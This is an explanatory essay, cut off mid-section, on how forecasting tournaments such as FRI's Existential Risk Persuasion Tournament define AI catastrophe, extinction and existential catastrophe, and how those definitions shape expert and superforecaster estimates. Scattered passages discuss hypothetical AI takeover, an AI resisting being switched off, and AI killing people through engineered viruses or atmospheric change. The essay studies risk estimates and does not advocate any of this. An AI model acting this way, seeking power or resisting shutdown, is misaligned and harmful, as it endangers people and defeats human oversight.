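# How forecasting tournaments define AI catastrophe and extinction, and what the definitions do to the estimates

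## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people put probabilities on future events and earn rewards for accuracy. Most tournaments deal with elections, prices and conflicts a year or two away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held one on global catastrophes, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated how likely artificial intelligence, among other dangers, was to kill a tenth of all people, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

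The AI experts among them gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. The difference may come partly from what the two groups expect from AI and partly from how the questions were defined. The questions set a death toll, a rule for when AI counts as the cause, and an end date, and the answers would have been different if FRI had set these differently.

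### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question is a statement about the future plus its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the question ends in yes or no. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger gave the example of an XPT question that asked when an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The criteria required that the system do most of the writing with minimal human input, and that this either be known or be confirmed by a panel. Without such rules, some forecasters would count a novelist's book that a chatbot had redrafted, and others would not.

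A forecasting question about extinction needs a population threshold. If a disaster left 3,000 people on scattered islands, one forecaster might call that extinction with a delay of a few generations and another might call it survival. Their probabilities would then differ even if they pictured the same disaster and thought it equally likely. The XPT removed this ambiguity by defining extinction as a fall of the human population below 5,000. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. A date matters just as much, because someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2150 and someone who is sure that it never will should both answer zero for extinction by 2100.

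Estimates from before the tournament are hard to compare for these reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, sets several of them beside the XPT's. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which is a broader outcome than extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom's 5% was for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% covered only the period to 2070. These figures therefore don't show whether Ord was more worried than the others.

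Karger recalled that definitions of AI risk in the literature ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. He and his colleagues spent about six months on definitions. He said forecasters got about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe, so that they would at least start with the same event in mind.

### Who took part

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, the full tournament report that Karger and colleagues published in July 2023, lists 169 forecasters, 80 of them experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The other 89 forecasters were superforecasters, whom Tetlock's earlier research had identified by their accuracy on geopolitical questions. FRI's own posts give conflicting counts. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, in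 a companion post with FRI, reports the reverse. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The experts were a mixed group. FRI approached organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then selected applicants based on their publications and work history. The experts they chose included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students and generalists from think tanks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues warn that the experts are not a representative sample of their fields.

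Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, took part in the tournament. In an account that Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. So the experts' median is best read as the view of about thirty people who volunteered for months of forecasting and whom FRI's analysts classed as AI experts, which may not match the view of AI researchers at large.

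### The four stages

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament for its own estimates of biological risk. All participants had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run.

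Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. FRI then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, with the experts' fields mixed, and they revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and forecast again. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words in total. FRI paid prizes for good rationales, and for the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Alongside the tournament, FRI put some of the questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

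The teams were merged so that each side could try to persuade the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

### The medians

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. The medians below come from the tournament report, as reproduced by Hadshar, and cover 88 superforecasters and the AI experts who answered (30 on catastrophe, 29 on extinction). The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

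| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio gap | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| Extinction (population below 5,000) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

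A median is the middle answer when a group's answers are sorted from lowest to highest. It suits these forecasts because they range over several powers of ten, so an average would mostly reflect the few highest. If 87 superforecasters had answered 0.38% for extinction and one had answered 50%, the average would be 0.94%, but the median would still be 0.38%.

However, a median doesn't show the spread of forecasts around it, and in a small group it can shift when a few people leave. After the tournament, FRI ran a survey that only some participants answered. Hadshar gives the tournament medians for just those people. Their median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for the 78 superforecasters and 2% for the 21 experts. The expert median was a third lower than in the full tournament because it included fewer experts, not because anyone had changed a forecast. The ratio between the two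 groups' medians hardly changed.

FRI also asked about catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These totals are easy to confuse with the AI figures. Karger himself, later in the interview with Rodriguez, cites 6% and 1% from memory as the forecasts of AI extinction. A reader also can't subtract the AI row from the totals to find the risk from other causes, because the expert totals pool all 80 experts while the AI row covers only the AI specialists, and because medians can't be subtracted this way.

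### Two ways to measure a gap

Where the two groups disagree most depends on how the gap between their medians is measured. The ratio gap is one group's median divided by the other's, and the point gap is the difference between the medians in percentage points. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', but the point gap is only 0.02 percentage points. For catastrophe by 2100, the ratio gap is under six and the point gap is almost ten percentage points.

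FRI's announcement, for instance, says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Karger's figures for nuclear extinction by 2100 are 0.5% for the nuclear experts and 0.07% for the superforecasters. That gap is 0.43 percentage points, about a sixth of the gap for AI, which makes AI look like a special case. But the nuclear experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters', and the ratio for AI is only slightly higher, at eight, so by this measure the experts on both subjects look similarly pessimistic.

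Ratios are less reliable when the probabilities are very small. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is one in a million. If it had been one in a hundred thousand, the ratio would have dropped from 200 to 20, and probably no one can tell those two probabilities apart by reflection. Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The 2100 figures are less affected by this problem, so they are better for comparing definitions.

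### Three ways a gap can come from definitions

On his blog, Alexander considered whether bad incentives, forecasters out of their depth, or a date too early to reflect the AI progress of 2023 could explain away the tournament's results. He found none of these sufficient and concluded that the disagreement was real and strong. He may well be right, but he did not ask how much the wording of the questions contributed to the size of the gap. Although both groups answered the same text, the wording could have affected the gap in any of three ways.

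One explanation for the gap is that people read the same words differently. The XPT question asked for the probability that AI "will cause" human extinction or a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar reports that teams' rationales included bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and in each of these something other than an AI does the killing. Two forecasters might both see a 5% chance that terrorists wipe out humanity with a virus that an AI helped them design, and a 1% chance that an AI system does it on its own initiative. If one blames the AI in both cases and the other blames the terrorists for the virus, they will answer 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference, even though they agree on how likely each event is.

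Detailed criteria are meant to prevent such confusion, and months of discussion should have exposed any that remained. But the discussion was thin in places. McCluskey complained that it was spread over too many questions, since the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to take on more. The question about extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control provides a better check. The experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004% by 2100, which suggests they agreed on what extinction meant. If they read the AI question differently, they more likely differed over the word "cause".

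The threshold can also leave out what one group fears. Suppose two forecasters each see a 10% chance that AI systems permanently take control of the world, but one expects the systems to kill almost everyone and the other expects them to leave most people alive. The first would answer 10% to the XPT's extinction question and the second close to zero, though both would answer 10% to a question about losing control. Leaving out such outcomes can also hide disagreement. If mainly the experts fear a bad future without mass death, the XPT's two thresholds understate their worry, and a wider definition would move the groups' estimates further apart.

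A question's deadline can also make forecasters seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous when they disagree only about timing. Suppose two people both think it 10% likely that AI will some day cause human extinction. The first expects all of the danger to fall before 2100. The second expects AI to develop more slowly and puts four fifths of the danger after that date. Asked about extinction by 2100, the first answers 10% and the second answers 2%.

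The forecasters in the virus example expect exactly the same future, so their gap comes entirely from the definition. In the threshold and deadline examples, the forecasters do disagree about how an AI takeover would go or how soon the danger would come, and only the size of their gap depends on the threshold or deadline FRI chose. Changing that threshold or deadline and asking again, preferably with the same people, would show how much the gap depends on it.

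## What death toll counts as catastrophe or extinction

FRI asked the XPT's forecasters about two death tolls, so the results show how the gap between domain experts and superforecasters changes with the threshold. For 2100, the experts' estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, while the difference shrank from 9.9 to 2.6 percentage points. How to interpret this change depends on which futures count as catastrophe but not extinction, and which count as neither.

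### The wording of the two thresholds

For extinction, FRI asked how likely it was that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date, as quoted by Hadshar. Under the catastrophe rule, more than 10% of humans must die within five years. This closely resembles a question about engineered pathogens, quoted by Clancy, in which a pathogen had to be "the cause of death" for over 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, with all of these deaths falling within the period.

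The catastrophe threshold is 10% of the population, so the number of deaths it requires changes as the population does. In late 2022, when there were about 8 billion people, it was 800 million, more than the population of Europe. With 10 billion people, it would be 1 billion.

The threshold also refers to deaths, not to a fall in population, which can be smaller because births continue. Hadshar cites a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, about an AI failure that "reduces the human population by >10%". If AI systems killed 850 million people over five years while births and other deaths stayed at 2022 levels, the population would fall by only about 500 million, or 6%, because births exceeded deaths by roughly 70 million in 2022. The XPT question would resolve yes and the Metaculus question would resolve no.

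The extinction threshold is a population of 5,000. That is one person for every 1.6 million alive in 2022, a fall of 99.99994%. Deaths from any cause count towards the fall, and so does a decline that happens because people stop having children.

Neither Hadshar nor Alexander gives FRI's reasons for choosing 10%, five years and 5,000. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of research on extinction risks, notes that the Global Challenges Foundation also uses a threshold of 10% of the world's population. The same review mentions that Bostrom and Ćirković use a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, which is an eightieth of what the XPT required in 2022.

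The choice of death toll makes a large difference to the estimates. The superforecasters' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 4%. FRI left the 10% threshold out of the main tournament because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information, but asked about it in a later survey, where the superforecasters' median was 0.8%. Raising the death toll tenfold cut the estimate to a fifth, though not all of the forecasters answered the survey. If FRI had asked about AI killing 1% of humanity, both groups' estimates would probably have been well above the ones it published.

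### Cases on either side of the line

Few events in history, and perhaps none, meet the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. If 20% of people die at an even pace over 30 years, about 3.3% die in each five-year period, a third of the XPT's threshold. For either event to qualify, more than half of its deaths would have to fall within five years. The Black Death might come close, since its first wave crossed most of Europe in about that time, but the medieval figures are too rough to tell.

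This lack of precedents affected the forecasts. Alexander notes that the two groups gave similar answers where past data were clear, as with natural pandemics, but disagreed about things that had never happened. On one team, some members argued for a low forecast on AI catastrophe partly because the base rate, the past frequency of such events, was so low.

Some invented cases show what counts as catastrophe or extinction under the rules. In each, AI is clearly the cause and everything happens before 2100.

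| What happens | Catastrophe? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of people die within a year, and then the deaths stop | No | No |
| 30% of people die at an even pace over 20 years | No | No |
| People gradually stop having children, and nobody dies early | No | No, unless fewer than 5,000 are left |
| Everyone but 6,000 people dies within a year | Yes | No |
| AI systems take all power, and people live on under them | No | No |

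The attack in the 9% case would kill 720 million people, making that year by far the deadliest in history. The question resolves no only because the deaths stop before reaching 10%. If the attack also ruined harvests and another 90 million people starved two years later, the total would pass 10% within five years and the question would resolve yes.

If 30% of 8 billion people, or 2.4 billion, died at an even rate over 20 years, 600 million would die in each five-year period, or 7.5% of the original population. The share rises as the population shrinks, but even with no births it reaches only 9.7% in the last five years, which is below the 10% threshold. The question can therefore resolve no after 2.4 billion deaths over 20 years, but yes after 801 million within five. A forecaster who expects AI to cause harm slowly, for instance through decades of famine and war in a world economy that no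 longer depends on human labor, might have to put the probability at zero despite expecting more deaths than a colleague who puts it at 10%.

A fall in births can in principle take the population below 5,000 without any catastrophe, but too slowly to matter for the XPT. If all births stopped in 2030, the youngest people in 2100 would be about 70, and hundreds of millions of people would still be alive.

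Most people would say humanity had been effectively wiped out if only 6,000 people survived, but the answer would be no unless that number fell below 5,000 by the end of 2100. Few forecasters are likely to have pictured a disaster that leaves between 5,000 and 10,000 people alive, so the exact cutoff probably had little effect on the medians. The last case in the table matters more because some people who worry about AI expect that kind of future, and neither XPT threshold covers it.

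### How much of the gap each threshold accounts for

A probability of extinction can be split into two parts:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Here P(extinction given catastrophe) is the chance that AI goes on to kill nearly everyone if it kills a tenth of humanity. The equation assumes that every extinction includes a catastrophe in the XPT's sense. Over centuries, AI could cause extinction without one by killing 9% of people every five years, but there is not enough time for that by 2100. Fewer than 16 five-year periods fall between the tournament and 2100, and a loss of just under 10% in each would leave 19% of the population, about 1.5 billion people. Even if births had stopped as well, many millions of old people would still be alive. So a forecaster who thinks that AI will cause extinction by 2100 should also expect a catastrophe by then.

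Dividing the median forecast of extinction by 2100 by the median forecast of catastrophe puts the chance of extinction, given catastrophe, at 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% / 2.13%) and 25% for the experts (3% / 12%).

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction given catastrophe (implied) | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 18% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 25% | 3% |
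| Ratio gap | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Share of the extinction gap (log scale) | 84% | 16% | 100% |

The gap over extinction is a factor of 7.9, which is the 5.6-fold gap over whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity multiplied by a further 1.4. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so they can divide the gap into shares. On a logarithmic scale, the gap over killing a tenth of humanity accounts for 84% of the gap over extinction.

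The same point can be made without logarithms. Suppose the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 12% for catastrophe and kept their own 18% for what follows. They would then have put extinction at 2.1%, not far from the experts' 3%. If they had instead kept their 2.13% for catastrophe and accepted the experts' 25%, they would have said 0.53%, and the experts' figure would still have been more than five times theirs. For 2100, then, the two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will kill people on a huge scale, and much less about whether it would stop before killing everyone. (For 2030 and 2050 the ratio gap grows far more between the two thresholds.)

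Extinction is one way for a catastrophe to end, so both groups had to give it a lower probability. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, so the gap between the groups could not have been more than three percentage points even if every superforecaster had answered zero. The smaller gap therefore does not show that the groups agreed about extinction.

For biological risk, the choice of threshold seems to determine whether experts and superforecasters look fairly close or very far apart, whereas for AI they are far apart either way. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%, 2.6 times the superforecasters'. But when Clancy estimated the yearly extinction risk from such dangers, he put the experts' figure at 140 times the superforecasters'. He used his own model to convert the forecasts, so the two ratios aren't strictly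 comparable.

The 84% comes from dividing one median by another, so it may not be what the median forecaster believes. Suppose three people give catastrophe 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which suggests a 5% chance of extinction given catastrophe. But the three people's own conditional chances are 90%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%. The XPT had no conditional question that would give the real figure.

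This can happen with real forecasts, as Metaculus shows. Hadshar lists its figures for 2100 as 3.99% for an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% and 1.9% for extinction, which would put the chance of extinction given such a failure at 48%. In August 2025, Metaculus had a direct forecast of 22% that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the population by 95% or more. That range includes extinction as well as outcomes with up to 400 million survivors, so its probability should be higher than 48%, but it is less than half that. The forecasts come from different years and different people, which may explain some of the mismatch.

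The XPT's forecasts also vary widely. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's raw data, covers 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and experts. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. With the zeros removed and the yearly risks converted into a total for the whole period, the forecasts range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The difference between 18% and 25% is small compared with that range and could easily be due to who happened to take part. If the experts' median for extinction had been 2.1% instead of 3%, the two implied chances would have been equal and the whole ratio gap would have appeared at the lower threshold.

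Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in this set gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the five experts gave 3% and 0.24%. The experts' median was 1.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 2.7 times for extinction, so only half of the extinction gap appears at the lower threshold. Five experts are too few to overturn the result for the full groups, but given this difference, it is safer to conclude that most of the gap appears at the lower threshold than to put the share at 84%.

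### Would anyone survive in remote places?

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably not cause extinction. One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments by whether they support high or low forecasts, not by who made them, but this argument probably came mostly from the superforecasters, since they gave the lower forecasts.

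Part of the argument is that some people would be hard to reach. People live almost everywhere, including about two million in the Sahara, and one team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. These tribes don't depend on power grids or shipping, so they would survive the collapse of both, and a virus that spreads from person to person may never reach them. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That is 160 times the XPT's threshold, although several pathogens released together might come closer to killing everyone. Forecasters also expected people to fight back. An AI trying to kill everyone would first need chip factories, mines and robots, and the armed forces of several nuclear powers would have time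 to attack them.

The other part is that an AI might have no motive to kill the last survivors. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to treat a village in Papua New Guinea as a threat. Even a "paperclip maximizer", the hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, might not search every small island for people to use as raw material. One team compared the survivors to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they could hardly threaten it.

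Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI could kill people everywhere, in the Sahara as well as in New York, without targeting them or being hostile to them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or use up the Earth's matter for computing hardware. Some added that an advanced AI could invent weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

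Each side seems right about the AI it has in mind. Remoteness protects people well against an AI that can design a virus or set off a nuclear war, but not against one that can change the atmosphere. An AI of the first kind could already kill a tenth of humanity. So the probability a forecaster gives to extinction, given a catastrophe, should depend mostly on how powerful they expect the AI behind the catastrophe to be. Alexander suggests that AI could kill many people but not everyone if humans won a war against it, if it only helped terrorists build a bioweapon, or if it defeated humanity and let the survivors live.

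The superforecasters' figures for AI don't resemble their figures for nuclear war, as they would if the superforecasters had found the argument about remote places decisive. The table shows their median for extinction by 2100 divided by their median for catastrophe, for each danger Hadshar lists.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
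| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Causes outside human control (such as asteroids) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens (later survey) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens (later survey) | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

These are also ratios of medians, but the differences are large enough to hold despite some error. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about ten times as likely to cause extinction. Alexander guesses this is because AI, unlike a bomb or a virus, can deliberately go after survivors. So the superforecasters evidently gave the replies some weight.

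The threshold of 5,000 somewhat strengthens the argument about remote places, because the question would resolve no even if only the uncontacted tribes survived. With a threshold of 50,000, an AI could leave all of those tribes alone and still cause extinction as defined, though it would have to kill nearly all of the two million people in the Sahara.

Some forecasters may also not have taken the number literally. A disaster that kills 99.99% of people and one that kills 99.99994% both feel like the end of humanity, but the first leaves 160 times as many people alive as the definition of extinction allows. Forecasters who had the first in mind will have given probabilities that are too high for the question as written. If more experts than superforecasters did this, some of the difference between 25% and 18% comes from how they read the question rather than what they expect AI to do. But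 that difference accounts for only about a sixth of the gap between the two groups.

### Why the tournament did not ask about loss of control

A reader of Hadshar's post asked why a tournament named after existential risk covered only catastrophe and extinction. Philosophers also use "existential catastrophe" for futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The reader wondered whether FRI chose the two death tolls because they were easier to turn into precise questions. Someone who worked on FRI's follow-up project, but not on the XPT's questions, replied that this was probably the reason.

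The reason is plausible, because officials can estimate the death toll after a disaster, but it is much harder to establish whether humanity has lost control. People might still vote and pass laws while AI systems decided everything important. Observers could then disagree about who was in charge, and even more about whether the change was permanent.

But FRI did include a question that calls for judgement. The XPT relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to decide when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across the board, had arrived. It could have named a person or panel to rule on loss of control in the same way. Forecasters would then have been predicting the ruling as well as the event, but the tournament accepted that drawback for the question on artificial general intelligence.

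The reader also assumed that forecasts of existential risk would have fallen between those for extinction and those for catastrophe. That would be true if every loss of control killed at least a tenth of humanity. If AI systems could take over without killing that many people, a takeover could be more likely than a catastrophe.

Some forecasters put the risk much higher. In the comments on FRI's post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader brought up Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe is less than a tenth of that. A reply argued that the two figures were hard to compare directly, but that a difference this large suggested a real disagreement as well. Samotsvety's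 forecasters may expect more danger from AI, or they may think many possible takeovers would leave most people alive. We can't tell which, because different people answered different questions.

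## Wider definitions: existential catastrophe, mass death and AI takeover

In April and May 2023, FRI asked 22 people about several kinds of AI disaster, from near-extinction to widespread misery. The study asked the same people every question, unlike the comparison of the XPT with Samotsvety, so it shows how the gap between two groups' estimates changes with the definition.

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Alexander and some other readers of the XPT had suspected that the superforecasters never had time to absorb the arguments about AI, and FRI wanted to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the design and results.

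### Two groups chosen for their disagreement

FRI recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people who would probably put the risk of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

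The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

FRI chose people from the two ends of the debate, so the gaps in this study can't be compared directly with those in the XPT. Someone who gave the XPT experts' median of 3% for extinction would have been too worried to join the skeptics, and probably not worried enough to join the concerned group. The skeptics' estimates were also low for superforecasters. Their median for existential catastrophe was about 0.1%, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction, which is mostly a narrower outcome.

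### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any of these three outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.

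World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic test requires a fall of about 99%, to $1 trillion. Divided among 8 billion people, that is $125 a year each, far less than the poorest people live on today. One skeptic concluded that a collapse this deep would mean that at least 85% of humanity had died. That seems about right, since the remaining 1.2 billion people would have a little over $2 a day each.

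In most respects, this definition is slightly wider than the XPT's definition of extinction. If 900,000 people survived a disaster and their descendants never recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe, though the number of survivors is far above the XPT's threshold of 5,000. But the XPT's definition also covers population collapses from which humanity later recovers. If the population fell to 4,000 in 2090 and grew back to millions over the next thousand years, the XPT question would resolve yes but the 2023 question would resolve no.

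Even a participant who studied the definition for weeks could misread it. The skeptic who worked out the 85% figure first forecast 0.1%. This person had focused on the phrase "million years" and overlooked that a collapse this century could count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. The skeptic raised the forecast to 0.3%, partly because of noticing this, and later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because of the calculation about economic collapse. These changes are small in percentage points, but doubling a forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% would halve the ratio between a higher forecast and this one.

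### Why FRI left out dystopia and lost potential

FRI first wanted a broader definition, close to Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even if billions of people live under it. Josh Rosenberg of FRI (Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum) explained that the team gave this up because, after interviewing several experts, they could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" and had even more trouble with the loss of potential. They settled on the narrower definition after some key people on the concerned side agreed to it.

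Others besides FRI face this difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that extinction alone is too narrow, because other futures could be about as bad. Her examples are a war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilization, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. FRI's definition would cover the war or pandemic if the collapse was deep enough. It would not cover the totalitarian regime, and would cover the climate case only if almost nobody could live on the Earth or the economy nearly disappeared.

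Ord's wording covers such futures, but "potential" is hard to define. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects with the example of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. By that definition, humanity's potential would be undiminished, because the best future would still be possible, yet most people would call such a takeover a catastrophe.

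Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible from now on. But Greaves points out that people fear a lasting dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to act wisely, so a definition that assumes wise action leaves that danger out.

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. This definition handles the dictatorship well, but it would make a poor forecasting question. A judge would have to decide how good each possible future is, how likely each one is, and what fraction is "large" (she suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable). Two forecasters who expected the same events could also give different answers because they valued those events differently.

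Permanence is also hard to verify. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes the regime will fall. A panel resolving a question about "unrecoverable dystopia" in 2100 might likewise be unable to tell whether recovery was possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that evidence of severe or long-lasting harm doesn't establish that the harm is permanent.

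Greaves notes that a definition can avoid value judgements by describing the most important cases in factual terms, though this usually makes it narrower. FRI did this when it replaced lost potential with limits on population and world output. With these limits, forecasters at least know what they are estimating, although nobody can wait a million years to see whether a collapse is permanent. But the question no longer covered some of the futures that made people want a broader term than extinction.

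### How the gap changes with the definition

FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. A separate survey covered a cluster of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The table gives the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report, along with gaps calculated from those medians.

| AI causes, by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio gap | Point gap |
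|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (start of study) | 25% | 0.10% | 250 | 24.9 |
| Existential catastrophe (end of study) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the cluster of bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |

Eight weeks of discussion changed the forecasts much less than a change of definition did. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points. Six members lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public having begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, not to the skeptics' arguments.

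At the end of the study, the ratio gap was 167 for existential catastrophe and 4.6 for the cluster, but the point gap was larger for both wider definitions than for existential catastrophe. Whether a wider definition brings the groups closer together therefore depends on which gap is used.

The ratio between two groups' forecasts can shrink even if neither group changes its view of existential catastrophe. Suppose both groups saw an extra 7% chance of some lesser AI disaster. Adding it to their final forecasts of existential catastrophe would give 27% and 7.12%. The ratio would fall from 167 to 3.8 because the new totals include a risk the groups agree on, but the difference would still be 19.9 percentage points.

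The large ratios are also sensitive to individual forecasts and to whether medians or averages are compared. The skeptics' final forecasts ran from one in a million to 2%, and the next skeptic above the median gave 0.2%. If that had been the median, the ratio between the groups' medians would have been 100 instead of 167. The ratio between their averages, 23.8% and 0.46%, is 52.

The question about the death of 60% of humanity helps to separate disagreement over whether AI will kill most people from disagreement over whether it would then wipe out humanity. Dividing the probability of existential catastrophe by the probability of mass death gives the implied chance that mass death would become an existential catastrophe. This is 63% to 78% for the concerned group and 10% to 12% for the skeptics, depending on whether one uses the forecasts from the end or the start of the study. A similar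 calculation for the XPT, which used a death toll of 10%, gives 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups in the 2023 study therefore disagreed much more than the XPT groups about whether AI would stop short of wiping out humanity.

Even so, on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of their gap over existential catastrophe was present in their forecasts of mass death. This supports Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive. The calculation is rough, because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median ratio, and because humanity could die out without 60% of people dying in any five-year period. A skeptic whom FRI calls Blake made the second point, writing that an AI that could live forever would have no reason to hurry and might sterilize people slowly instead. Blake gave a 0.2% chance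 of existential catastrophe and a 1.5% chance of the death of 60% of humanity.

### Similar totals can hide different fears

The cluster had six outcomes, defined to be mutually exclusive. Three were extinction caused by AI, through human misuse, the AI's own intention or an accident. The fourth was a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level without extinction. The last two were a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10, caused either by people using AI to do great harm, for instance by building a surveillance state, or by AI without human direction.

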